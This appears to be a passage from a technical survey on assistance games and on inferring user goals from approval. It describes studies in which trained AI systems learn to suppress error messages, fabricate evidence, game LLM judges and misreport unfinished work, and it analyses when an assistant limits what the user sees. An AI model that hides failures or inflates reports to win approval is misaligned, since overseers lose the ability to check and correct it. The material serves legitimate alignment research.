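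This calculation assumes the assistant knows the goal. Suppose instead that the gain is wt and the assistant doesn't know w. The 18% acceptance rate at t = 3 fits a user with w = 1 and ρ = 0.5 and a user with w = 0.4 and ρ = 0.3 equally well. A second proposal at t = 1 helps to distinguish them, because the first user accepts it 62% of the time and the second 52%. So the assistant still has to combine the most informative single proposal with proposals of other sizes.

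Information about ρ is also worth having only if it changes what the assistant does next. Zhu and colleagues use the frontier to explain why planning helps, but the planner's objective is still the value of the final work. They also show that the value gained from learning is at most M√(I/2), where I is the mutual information, in nats, between the answer and everything hidden about the user, and M measures how strongly later value depends on the assistant's belief. Planning around the answers therefore can't gain much if no available answer would teach the assistant much.

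### When users defer more to larger changes

The result depends on users leaning towards rejection as proposals grow. Evidence on the direction of that lean is weak and conflicting, so the opposite case deserves the same treatment. Suppose the default favours acceptance more strongly with distance:

P(accept) = σ(κ[ΔV + ρg(d)])

Here ρ measures deference instead of reluctance. The derivative ∂p/∂ρ changes sign, but squaring removes the sign, so the information is again κ²g(d)² · p(1 − p). The same proof works with acceptance and rejection swapped. The user will probably accept the most informative proposal, provided ρg(d) eventually outgrows the gain or loss.

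If proposals get worse with distance, so that ΔV = −t, and the other numbers stay the same, every acceptance probability in the table becomes a rejection probability. At t = 2, the user is equally likely to accept or reject a proposal worth −2. The information still peaks near t = 3.03, where the proposal is worth about −3 and the user accepts it about 83% of the time.

Probing therefore does much more harm in the second case than in the first. In the first, the assistant offers an improvement worth 3 and the user usually declines, which leaves the work unchanged and loses only time. In the second, the assistant offers a change worth −3 and the user usually accepts it, with an average loss of about 2.5 per probe. Sticking to good proposals avoids this damage but teaches the assistant very little. If ΔV = +t for this user, the information never exceeds about 0.33, less than a thirtieth of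 the peak for bad proposals, because the user would accept nearly all the good ones anyway.

The assistant could propose to undo the damage, and in this model the user would almost certainly agree. But the assistant may not know that the change was bad, since that can depend on the goal, and some changes, such as deleting a database or sending an email, can't be undone. These are good reasons to measure deference with planted proposals that have no real effect, as Anthropic did with its altered permission prompts, and to keep harmful probes out of C(s) during real work.

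### The branching corridor

Zhu and colleagues' larger simulation tests whether an assistant does better by breaking a valuable change into pieces the user can check. A two-step corridor leads from the start to a junction with four branches of four steps each. The user wants to reach the end of one branch, and the assistant has five proposals to get there. In the main condition, the junction is worth 1.5. Each step along the right branch adds 2, so its end is worth 9.5, and each step along a wrong branch subtracts 3.

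With ρ = 0.3, κ = 1 and a squared-distance penalty, a jump from the start to the right end covers six steps. The gain is 9.5 and the penalty is 0.3 × 36 = 10.8, so the user accepts with probability σ(−1.3), about 21%. A move of three steps, to the first state on the right branch, has a gain of 3.5 and a penalty of 2.7, so the user accepts it with probability σ(0.8), about 69%. Moving the remaining three steps to the right end has a gain of 6 and the same penalty, so the user accepts that move about 96% of the time.

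The assistant doesn't know which of the four branches is right, and users essentially never accept the end of a wrong one. Its first six-step jump should therefore succeed about 5% of the time, and in the simulations, 5% of first proposals succeeded for the one-step planner that inferred each user's ρ and κ. That planner kept proposing six-step jumps for the next three turns, probably because a rejection could mean either that the jump was too long or that the branch was wrong, as three of the four are. The other one-step planner assumed a population average of ρ = 0.18. At that value, the user would accept the right end 95% of the time, so long jumps looked very promising.

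| Planner | Reached the preferred end | Average final value |
|---|---|---|
| Random proposals | 9.5% | 3.51 |
| Highest-value state, ignoring the cost of checking | 0% | 1.29 |
| One step, population average for ρ and κ | 20.0% | 1.90 |
| One step, inferring ρ and κ | 21.5% | 2.84 |
| Two steps, updating the belief | 51.5% | 5.62 |
| Two steps, holding the belief fixed | 76.5% | 7.60 |
| Two steps, knowing everything about the user | 99.0% | 9.41 |

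The full two-step planner more than doubled the success rate of the best one-step planner. Its first proposal was always four steps long, which takes the user to the second state on a branch. Users accepted only 17.5% of these proposals, but the assistant was guessing among four branches, and an acceptance both identified the right branch and brought the user within two steps of the end. Random proposals also left users with better work on average than either one-step planner, presumably because some happened to be short.

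The paper's appendix reports an awkward result. The planner that did not account for what it would learn from the next answer succeeded 76.5% of the time, far more often than the one that did. Zhu and colleagues explain that anticipating the update is partly redundant, because both planners update their beliefs after every real answer and the proposals along the branches are informative even when they weren't planned to be.

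That explains why anticipation might not help, but it doesn't explain a loss of 25 percentage points. If its prior was right, a planner that looked ahead to the end of the episode could not do worse on average by taking future learning into account. This planner looks only two proposals ahead in an episode of five, so its plans may work well over two proposals but badly over the full episode. The test also fixed ρ at 0.3, while the assistant considered values from 0.01 to 0.36, and a plan that is good on average over that range can be poor near the top of it. Either could be responsible for the loss, and a run with deeper search would help show which.

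So the corridor results are good evidence for looking more than one proposal ahead when checking is difficult. The only evidence for deliberately planning to learn comes from the probe-commit task, which Zhu and colleagues designed to isolate it. Looking ahead helped only under some conditions. The full planner did no better than the stronger one-step planner when ρ was 0.18, because users could manage long jumps. It also lost its advantage when the shared corridor was worth more, because simple planners could then do well there.

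The simulations are limited because their users follow the assumed response model exactly. The probe-commit calculation shows what can go wrong when real users don't. Suppose users check one proposal in five and accept the rest unread, while the assistant still assumes the distance-penalty model. After an accepted probe, the assistant assigns 96% probability to the corresponding goal, when it should assign 53%. Its success rate falls from 76% to 56%, so the probe loses nearly all its value.

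Scale is a second limit. The corridor has only 19 states, and the assistant tracks 1,152 combinations of goal, ρ and κ exactly. The work per decision grows with the square of the number of candidates, from roughly 1.5 million elementary operations with 18 candidates to about 4.6 billion with 1,000. A coding assistant would first have to generate a short list of candidates, and planning could not recover a good small step missing from that list. It would also need a measure of difficulty suited to code in place of the number of steps between two states.

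### Advising users who also act for themselves

In ProSE's accept-or-reject version, nothing changes unless the user accepts a proposal. De Peuter and Kaski's assistant plans for users who keep working and may or may not take its advice. It uses a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of each option by simulating many possible futures.

The planner begins each simulation by drawing one possible user, with a goal and a set of biases, from the assistant's current belief. It then gives this user advice, draws a response from the user model, and repeats these two steps to a fixed depth. It favours advice that has scored well but also tries advice it has rarely tested. At the end, it uses the resulting reward to update a running average for each piece of advice it gave.

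The planner stores these averages separately for each history of advice and outcomes. Simulated users who would respond differently reach different branches of the tree, so the averages after a rejection come mostly from the kinds of user who would have rejected the advice. This has the same effect as updating the belief after each possible response, without calculating every updated belief. The planner can therefore handle far more states than Zhu and colleagues' exact method. Even so, the day-trip experiment used 750,000 simulations to plan each piece of advice, searched only two steps deep, and took about ten hours of processor time per trip.

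In that experiment, simulated people planned a 12-hour trip, weighing their interest in 20 topics against admission costs. De Peuter and Kaski compared advice with leaving people alone and with several forms of automation, in which the assistant first learned the goal from actions or questions and then planned the trip. Over 75 runs, advice produced significantly better trips than every alternative from 18 interactions onwards. It began slowly because the user had to make every change. An assistant that could also edit the trip directly was ahead from eight interactions, but the user could no longer block a bad edit.

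Some of these users had the anchoring bias described earlier, a refusal to add distant places that works like a sharper distance penalty. After two interactions, the assistant could tell with 95% accuracy whether a user had this bias, and users were accepting a larger share of its advice. After ten interactions, acceptance fell sharply, although the assistant's estimate of the goal was no worse. The trips were filling up, and users had also become less willing to accept random suggestions. A designer who watched only the acceptance rate could easily have mistaken the drop for a failure of the user model.

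The second experiment used the stock-management task, with three products and 50 periods. The average total rewards over 20 runs were:

| Assistance | Total reward |
|---|---|
| None | 123.7 |
| Observe the user, then automate | 165.6 |
| Automate, handing back control when uncertain | 163.1 |
| Advice plus automation | 175.0 |
| Advice | 185.5 |
| Automation that knows the true goal | 187.6 |

Advice scored within about 1% of automation with perfect knowledge of the goal. It also beat versions of itself that assumed a fixed bias, which scored between 173.3 and 179.9. But users had to act in every period to get this result. With very little user effort, automating from the prior without consulting the user did best, and between 19 and 50 user actions, the mixture of advice and automation did best. Adding direct control improved the results for the trips but slightly lowered the final total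 here, so it isn't a reliable improvement even in simulation.

These results support planning over possible kinds of user and extend it to problems larger than the corridor. They provide little evidence about users who accept bad advice, since De Peuter and Kaski attribute much of the advantage over automation to users ignoring bad advice.

### Questions that are easy to answer

Active learning research has addressed a similar problem for longer. A robot learns what someone wants by choosing pairs of behaviours and asking which one they prefer. Asking doesn't change the task, so the robot can choose questions purely to learn, but the person still has to be able to answer them.

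*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) showed that volume removal, a popular method, can choose questions that users cannot reliably answer. The method picks the question whose answer should eliminate as many candidate goals as possible. If a robot has learned only that someone's preferred speed is between 0 and 10 metres per second, it will ask whether they prefer 4.9 or 5.1. A perfect answer would halve the possibilities, but nobody can see the difference. The paper also proved that two identical options achieve the best possible score under this method, even though the user's choice between them is pure chance. Volume removal works in practice partly because the search for the best question usually fails to find this optimum.

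Their alternative is to maximise information gain, which they write as a difference:

information gain = H(answer) − average over goals of H(answer given the goal)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is how unsure the robot is of the answer, and the second is how unsure the person would be when giving it. If the two options are identical, both terms are one bit, so the gain is zero. If a question splits the goals evenly and everyone can answer it with confidence, the gain is one bit. The bits per answer calculated earlier for careful and careless users come from the same formula.

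In simulations of four robot tasks, the robot learned the goal faster with information gain than with volume removal. Bıyık and colleagues then ran studies with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 people on a real robot arm, asking each person 15 questions from each method in random order. People found the information-gain questions significantly easier. For the two simulated tasks, they also compared the final behaviours and preferred the one learned from the information-gain questions.

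Information gain accounts for a question's difficulty only as far as the user model does. Bıyık and colleagues used the Boltzmann rule, under which a question is easy whenever the options differ greatly in value. That rule treats a proposed forty-file refactor as an easy question if it would greatly improve the code, even though the user would need an afternoon to answer it. They acknowledge that the accuracy of the user model limits their method. The method can also subtract a penalty from each question's information, and it stops asking when no question's information outweighs its penalty. For proposals, reading time would be an obvious penalty to include, but the designer would have to decide how many minutes of reading one bit of information justifies. Zhu and colleagues' planner avoids that conversion by valuing an answer only by how much it improves the resulting work.

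In an experiment in *DAPPER* (2025), which concerns robots learning skills from preferences, participants judged about 60% of the most similar pairs of options indistinguishable. Once a measure of the difference passed 0.4, they could always tell the two apart. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) argue that people also struggle to compare options with too little in common. In their response model, a person's error in judging an option grows with the option's distance from what the person wants, and the best question then compares two options a moderate distance apart.

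That is close to letting κ fall as proposals get larger. Under Zhu and colleagues' penalty, the user predictably rejects an oversized proposal, so the assistant learns little from the answer. With falling sharpness and no default, the answer approaches a coin toss, so the assistant learns just as little, but the proposal goes through about half the time. An assistant that is unsure which model fits therefore has a good reason to avoid very large proposals.

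A more direct approach is to ask people what they find easy to judge. In *Comparing Comparisons*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) show someone two pairs of robot behaviours, ask which pair is easier to tell apart, and then ask for a preference only within the easier pair. The first answer indicates how strong the preferences are, which an ordinary choice between two options doesn't show. Their method learned from fewer answers on standard benchmarks, particularly in simple control tasks.

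A coding assistant could adapt this by describing a refactor and a patch and asking which the user could review more confidently. The answer would give evidence about ρ without changing any code, so the question is a much safer probe for users who tend to accept whatever they are shown. However, the answer would measure only how easy the review seems, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' results suggest that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

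## Inferring the goal when the user judges by appearances

A careful user can still approve a failure if nothing on the screen reveals it, as in the earlier example of a refactor that breaks a billing job in code the user cannot open. The assistant should interpret the approval based on what the user believed had happened, which may differ from what did happen.

### When success and failure earn the same approval

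Suppose a clean refactor is worth 4 to the user, and one that breaks the billing job is worth −6. The tests pass either way. The user knows that refactors sometimes break things elsewhere and puts the chance at 10%, so a refactor with passing tests has an expected value of

0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−6) = 3

With κ = 1 and no default response, the user approves it with probability σ(3), about 95%.

| What happened | What the user sees | True value | Value the user expects | Chance of approval |
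|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean refactor | Tests pass | 4 | 3 | 95% |
| Billing job broken | Tests pass | −6 | 3 | 95% |

Suppose the assistant is unsure whether this user cares about billing at all. A user who doesn't care would value both outcomes at 4 and approve 98% of the time. The assistant breaks the job, and the user accepts. If the assistant assumes the user saw the damage, it compares 98% with σ(−6), or about 0.25%, the chance that a user who cares would accept the damage knowingly. It then moves from even odds to about 400 to 1 that the user doesn't care. But the user judges by appearances, so the assistant should compare 98% with 95%, which puts the probability that the user doesn't care at 51%.

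Knowing what the user believed prevents that mistake, but the approval rate still determines only the weighted average of the two values, not the value of a broken billing job on its own. A user who valued a clean refactor at 2 and a broken billing job at 12 would also expect a value of 3 and give the same answers.

### What happens when training rewards appearances

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which an evaluator compares two runs of a task and picks the better one. Write ξ for everything that happens in a run and O(ξ) for the part the evaluator sees. The goal θ takes the form of a return function G, where G(ξ) is the total discounted reward of the run. After seeing O(ξ), the evaluator gives each possible run ξ′ a probability B(ξ′ | O(ξ)), so the run appears to be worth

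G_obs(ξ) = Σ_ξ′ B(ξ′ | O(ξ)) · G(ξ′)

The evaluator follows the Boltzmann rule, but applies it to these apparent values:

P(prefer ξ₁ to ξ₂) = σ(β[G_obs(ξ₁) − G_obs(ξ₂)])

Standard RLHF treats the evaluator's answers as if the evaluator had seen both runs in full. If a given run always produces the same observations, RLHF with unlimited data learns G_obs, up to a constant. The trained system therefore maximises J_obs, the average of G_obs, instead of J, the average of G. An assistance game has the same problem if its response model assumes a fully informed user, because the assistant then infers G_obs from the user's answers and pursues it.

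The evaluator's ignorance would do no harm on average if they knew exactly how the system behaved. If one refactor in ten breaks the billing job, a user who expects a refactor to be worth 3 is right on average. Lang and colleagues note that J_obs equals J for an evaluator who knows the system's policy and reasons perfectly, even one who sees nothing. But training changes the policy. If the system starts to break the job every time, users who still expect one break in ten will keep approving refactors that are now worth −6.

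Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the trained policy with a truly optimal one. Both definitions use the average amounts by which the evaluator overestimates and underestimates runs.

- **Deceptive inflation:** the evaluator overestimates more, and J_obs is higher. The system makes its results look better than they are. The definition does not require any intention to deceive.
- **Overjustification:** the evaluator underestimates less, but J is lower. The system spends too much on showing that it did well.

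They prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever the policy that maximizes J_obs does not maximize J and the policy that maximizes J does not maximize J_obs. This is because J_obs − J equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. Switching from the policy that maximizes J to the one that maximizes J_obs raises J_obs and lowers J, so J_obs − J grows. So either the average overestimate has grown, which is deceptive inflation because J_obs is higher, or the average underestimate has shrunk, which is overjustification because J is lower, or both.

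In one example, an assistant installs software while an evaluator reads a log, and the assistant can suppress error messages. If the log doesn't mention a package, the evaluator has to guess whether the assistant hid a failed installation or never tried. An evaluator who thinks hiding is unlikely will prefer that log to one with an error, so the assistant learns to hide errors.

The other example, shown here with invented numbers, produces overjustification. Suppose a successful installation with a silent log is worth 4, but the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the assistant skipped the work, which would be worth 0. The silent success then looks worth 2. A long log proves that the installation worked, but the effort of reading it subtracts 1, so that success is worth 3 and looks worth 3. Training on approval therefore selects the long log, even though it is worth 1 less than the silent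 one.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) applies this setting to AI agents and points out that evaluators may also lack the time or capacity to assess a full record. A visible log with thousands of lines can therefore give an agent as much opportunity to overstate its work as a hidden log would.

### What feedback leaves open when the beliefs are known

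A natural repair is to include the evaluator's beliefs in the response model. Lang and colleagues work out exactly how much this achieves. Feedback still cannot detect a change to the return function if the change averages to zero under the evaluator's belief for every possible observation. In the billing example, one such change lowers the value of a clean refactor by 2 and raises the value of a broken job by 18, because 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 18 = 0.

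D must also be a change that some reward on individual states could produce, since returns are sums of such rewards. Lang and colleagues call the set of changes that meet both conditions the ambiguity, and write it as

ker B ∩ im Γ

Here B is the table of beliefs, ker B is the set of changes that average to zero under it, and im Γ is the set of return functions that rewards on states can produce. A return function fits all the feedback if and only if it equals G plus a change that lies in both sets, plus a constant. The constant doesn't affect which policy is best.

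The ambiguity can be dangerous. In the error-hiding example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so feedback determines only the average value of the two cases. A return function can therefore assign an enormous value to success with suppressed errors and still fit the feedback perfectly, and a system trained on that function would suppress errors. In the long-log example there is no ambiguity, so the feedback determines the goal.

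Lang and colleagues simulated four examples with two versions of RLHF. The standard version learned a suboptimal policy in all four. The version that knew the evaluator's beliefs found the best policy in three, but in the fourth its policy still hid errors. The researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that some ambiguity remained in that example too.

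They also prove that when the ambiguity is zero, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes at most a proportional error in the inferred return. The constant of proportionality can be large, however. Suppose the assistant already knows that a clean refactor is worth 4 and wants to find y, the value of a broken billing job. If it assumes that the user puts the chance of a break at p, then 3 = 4(1 − p) + py, so

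y = 4 − 1/p

If the assistant assumes the correct p of 10%, it infers that y is −6. With 5% it infers −16, and with 20% it infers −1. If it assumes more than 25%, it concludes that the user likes broken billing jobs. The assistant cannot learn p from feedback alone, for the same reason that it cannot separate a goal from a bias.

### Modelling beliefs about features

Nobody reviewing a refactor assigns a probability to every possible history of the program. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace those probabilities with beliefs about features, the higher-level properties that matter to the user. Each run has a list of true feature strengths λ(ξ), and the user gives each feature ω a weight R(ω). The return is the weighted sum

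G(ξ) = Σ_ω λ(ξ)(ω) · R(ω)

The user sees an observation o and forms beliefs ε(o) about the same features. The user's feedback is then

F(o) = Σ_ω ε(o)(ω) · R(ω)

(Lang and Forré write G_O for F.) The beliefs ε(o) can be wrong because the user did not see something or saw it without understanding it, so the model also covers someone who reads a security flaw without recognising it. Lang and Forré assume at first that λ and ε are known and only the weights are unknown. The assistant then finds weights that reproduce the user's feedback when applied to what the user believed, and applies those weights to what really happened.

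One of their examples has a user judging blocks of code by four features. The scores below are invented:

| Code block | Vulnerability | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity | User's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The feature columns show what the user believes, and the user missed a vulnerability in block 4. Block 4's score implies a weight of 2 for validity, and the other blocks' scores then imply −1 for syntax errors and 1 for simplicity. The weight for vulnerabilities could be anything, because the user never believed that one was present. An assistant could therefore fit all four scores perfectly with a goal that rewards vulnerabilities.

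If a fifth block is also valid but has a vulnerability that the user notices, and the user scores it −3, then vulnerability must have a weight of −5. The assistant can apply the weights to block 4's true features and get 2 − 5 = −3, although the user scored it 2. The user's mistake about block 4 does not mislead the assistant, because the assistant knows the user missed the vulnerability there and has seen how the user scores one they notice.

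In general, the ambiguity consists of the changes in return that come from reweighting features without changing any of the user's feedback. Lang and Forré write it as Λ(ker E ∩ V), where E turns weights into feedback, Λ turns weights into returns, and V is the set of weights that prior knowledge allows. The ambiguity vanishes if the true features of every possible run are a linear combination of the user's beliefs about the observations:

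λ(ξ) = Σ_o z_o · ε(o)

for some numbers z_o that depend on the run. The true return is then the same combination of the user's feedback, Σ_o z_o · F(o). If prior knowledge puts no limits on the weights, this condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

Prior knowledge can make up for missing observations. In an example about children's stories, three stories are too few to determine a child's taste for scary ones, but they are enough if we already know that a child who likes scariness dislikes moral lessons to the same degree.

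An assistant can infer the goal even if the user misjudges some proposals, but only if every kind of harm that matters shows up in some case where the user recognises it. The coding assistant therefore has to ask about some changes whose effect on billing is easy to see, such as a change that caused a past incident.

### Getting a belief model

The inference above assumes that the assistant knows which features the user cares about and what the user believes about them in each case. Lang and Forré relax this assumption by showing that the assistant can instead use a substitute model that "covers" the true one, meaning that it can represent every pairing of return and feedback that the true model could produce. A substitute covers the true model if some linear translation turns its features and beliefs into the user's. If the substitute covers the true model and leaves no ambiguity, the assistant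 infers the correct return without learning the user's actual features.

They propose to build the substitute from a foundation model, a large neural network trained on broad data. Its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes an input, would serve as the features. Earlier research found that simple linear maps can recover many human concepts from such activations. The procedure would be:

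1. Run what the user saw through a model adapted to share the user's beliefs, and record its activations.
2. Fit a set of weights that predicts the user's feedback from those activations.
3. Run the full record through the original model and apply the same weights to its activations.

Matching the user's beliefs in the first step is difficult, and Lang and Forré call it the most speculative part of their proposal. They suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, fine-tuning it to do so, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. Any of these could fail without anyone noticing. A model can imitate a person's mistaken answer while its activations still encode the truth, and then the fitted weights would attach the user's approval to the wrong features. Lang and Forré ran no experiments, so it is not yet known whether the method works.

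Their simplest case looks practical, though. If the only problem is missing information, and a more capable reader could not recover it from what the user saw, the same model can serve in both steps. The designer fits the reward on only what appeared on the user's screen, then applies it to the full record. A coding tool already has a record of which files, test results and messages it displayed. Standard RLHF would differ only in giving the reward model, the network that learns to predict human ratings, the full record during fitting. That difference causes the model to attach the user's approval to a broken billing job.

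### Evidence that approval can rise without correctness

In the best-known experiment with human evaluators, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on two tasks. In one, a model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its answer. They trained one version with a reward model fitted to general chatbot preferences and another with a reward model fitted to ratings of similar arguments. In the other task, a model wrote programs and was rewarded for passing each problem's two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

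People then judged outputs from before and after training on 250 questions per task. The 35 readers had three minutes for each answer, and the 10 programmers had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Correctness barely changed, but approval rose in all three settings:

| Setting | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
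| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The trained models invented evidence or cherry-picked it from the passages. The programs they wrote became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually check for.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code for the reading task. The code cut the passages so short that the model could not answer 86–88% of the questions in training, and the reward model never saw the passages. Under these conditions, the model could still learn to make its answers sound right, even though it could not learn to answer correctly.

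Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with a newer model that reasoned before each answer, and they gave both it and the reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy hardly improved, but it didn't fall as the reward rose either. They tested only the general-reward version and did not repeat the human study. The code for the programming experiment also cut off about a third of the problems, but they would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect there.

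*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team, who say they withheld the passages from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who cannot check a long text in the time they have. That is a reasonable experiment about limited evaluators, but the original paper did not describe it that way. Neither the original nor the corrected training covers the case that matters most here, in which the assistant knows the facts and the evaluator does not, because the original withheld the passage from both and the corrected version gave it to both. The reading results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, while the programming results are stronger evidence.

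Newer experiments mostly use language models as judges, so they show how training exploits a fallible judge but not how people would respond. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) includes a control that the dispute lacked. A model with 1.5 billion parameters gained about 5 points of accuracy when rewarded for correct answers, so it was able to improve, but it showed no such gain when a judge supplied the reward. A smaller model showed no detectable gain with either reward, so its result cannot show whether the judge's reward prevented improvement.

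Adding judges didn't solve the problem in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026). Three judges scored each answer, and the lowest score counted. After training, they accepted 73.3% of the wrong answers, up from 41.2%, while true accuracy stayed the same. A fourth judge, not used in training, also accepted wrong answers more often. In a small audit, a judge that first committed to its own answer accepted only about 1% of wrong ones. Answering first helps a judge who can work out the answer, but a user with no access to the billing code can't do that.

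Models can also learn from a judge's mistaken doubts. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), models learned to refuse questions they could answer correctly because the judge distrusted that kind of answer. A coding assistant whose good refactors are wrongly rejected during training might likewise stop offering them.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), accuracy improved at first and then collapsed while the judge's reward kept rising. Including correct answers for 1% or 10% of the training questions prevented the collapse. Planted proposals of known quality, which also help to identify a user's default response, could prevent a similar collapse when the user judges by appearances.

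Hidden failures also occur in agents without further training on approval. *DecepEval* (2026) includes a case study of an agent that had not delivered an implementation. The agent admitted this under neutral conditions, but under conditions designed to induce deception, its report conflicted with what it had done. Someone who saw only the report could not have told partial progress from a finished job.

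### Asking for feedback after the consequences

A designer can also wait until the result is visible and have the assistant learn from the user's reaction. Suppose the billing job fails overnight. With the values from the first example, a user who cares about billing would undo the refactor 99.8% of the time, and one who doesn't would undo it 1.8% of the time. Undoing it is therefore evidence that the user cares about billing, with a likelihood ratio of about 55 to 1, which the assistant could not get from the approval.

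*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in training without exposing anyone to bad outcomes. In ordinary RLHF, an evaluator rates a conversation partly by predicting how things will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that prediction. In the paper's method, hindsight simulation, the user first makes a decision. A separate world model, a program that predicts consequences, then simulates the outcome, and the evaluator gives feedback after seeing it. The world model may be wrong, but it doesn't receive the conversation as input. The chatbot's claims therefore don't affect the simulated outcome of a given decision, so it can't get a better rating by making them rosier.

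They tested this with shopping advice. The chatbot could see the features of three products, and the customer had to ask about them. True utility was −1 for a purchase that failed the customer's requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable purchase, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable product scored 1. Language models played the customers and evaluators during training. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while true utility fell below zero, and the chatbot learned to make false claims about features such as screen resolution. With hindsight feedback, both satisfaction and true utility rose.

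A study with 200 people then compared the two kinds of chatbot:

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome, so their ratings did not reveal that one chatbot was leading them into bad purchases. The participants chose from fixed questions and read prepared answers, which made the comparison controlled but simpler than a real conversation. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar effect of ordinary RLHF. After training, more than 80% of responses earned the top rating, while empty rhetoric, misleading true statements, vague wording and unverified claims all became more common on a shopping benchmark.

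Hindsight works well for a television because its resolution is plain once it arrives. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture complex processes with many stages. The billing example shows how much of the outcome has to come to light. Suppose that when the job breaks, the user learns of it before giving feedback with probability h, and otherwise hears nothing. Hearing nothing makes the user more confident, so the refactor then appears to be worth

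v(h) = (3 + 0.6h) / (1 − 0.1h)

On average, a refactor that breaks the job appears to be worth

−6h + (1 − h) · v(h)

If h is 10%, this is about 2.2, and breaking the job still looks much better than leaving the code alone. It falls below zero only when h exceeds about 36%. A nightly job would probably fail in time for the user to notice, but the harm from a refactor that makes code harder to maintain may take months to appear, and a security flaw may never be discovered. A simulation could show the user such consequences sooner, but only if the world model predicts them.

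Rejections are harder to correct this way because a rejected refactor has no consequences to observe. In the shopping study, people who bought nothing received no further information before their second rating. A simulation could show a user what a rejected refactor would have done, but the user would have to trust a prediction that is never tested in the real code.

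## Deciding what the user gets to see

Before a user answers a proposal, the assistant has usually chosen what they will see. It might show every changed line or a summary, the full test output or one green tick, all the available libraries or a short list. A system trained on approval can learn to hide its errors. An assistant that shares the user's reward gains nothing from hiding them, but Emmons and colleagues proved that it should still sometimes show the user less than it could.

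### Partial views and interference

In a partially observable assistance game, the user and the assistant share a reward that depends on θ, but each sees only part of the state of the world. Formally, the game is

M = ⟨S, {A_U, A_A}, T, {Θ, R}, {Ω_U, Ω_A}, O, P₀, γ⟩

The sets S, A_U, A_A and Θ contain the states, user actions, assistant actions and goals. The discount factor is γ, and T, R and P₀ are the same as in the basic game. The new parts are Ω_U and Ω_A, the sets of observations available to the user and the assistant, and O(o_U, o_A | s′, a_U, a_A), the probability of each pair of observations given the new state and the two actions. Each player's policy can depend only on that player's past observations and actions. A pair of policies is optimal if no other pair has a higher expected reward.

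An assistant's action interferes with the user's observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and given the user more information. Suppose the assistant has run a program's tests and can display either the full log or the word "passed". The user could work out the word from the log but not the log from the word, so displaying only the word is interference.

In general, let O_U(· | s, a_U, a) be the distribution of what the user sees in state s after the assistant's action a. An action â interferes if some action a has the same transitions and immediate rewards and, for every user action a_U, there is a random procedure F such that

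if o ~ O_U(· | s, a_U, a), then F(o) ~ O_U(· | s, a_U, â), for every state s

while no procedure works in the opposite direction. The requirement of equal effects matters. Skipping a test that takes an hour is not interference if the hour has a cost.

Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a user who knows the assistant's policy can still hold calibrated beliefs, which match the true frequencies. Suppose one refactor in ten breaks the billing job, and the assistant hides half of the failure messages. Then 5% of refactors break the job silently and 90% are clean. A user who knows the policy and sees no message puts the chance of a break at 5/95, or about 5%. That estimate is correct, although the user would be more certain if the assistant showed every failure message. The user's beliefs are also calibrated if the assistant's policy changes by a rule the user knows, or if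 the user has only a calibrated prior over policies.

Few people know their coding assistant's policy. A user who assumes that it reports every failure would put the chance of a break at zero when it reports none, and most people would say that user had been deceived.

### Three reasons to show less

When an assistant and a user share a goal, the assistant often does better by showing the user more. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant installs software on a machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so the user does nothing and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, the user runs the experiment only when the installation worked and averages 0.5. The optimal assistant therefore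 turns logging on, even though the log shows the user when the installation failed.

An assistant can help by hiding options when it knows something it cannot tell the user. For example, a user asks for a list of available versions of CUDA, software for running programs on graphics chips. Up to ten versions are available, but only some work with the user's other software, and only the assistant can see which. It can remove versions from the list but cannot send the user a message. The best policy is to remove every incompatible version, so that any version the user picks will work. If four versions were available and only one was compatible, a user who saw the full list would have a 25% chance of picking the right one.

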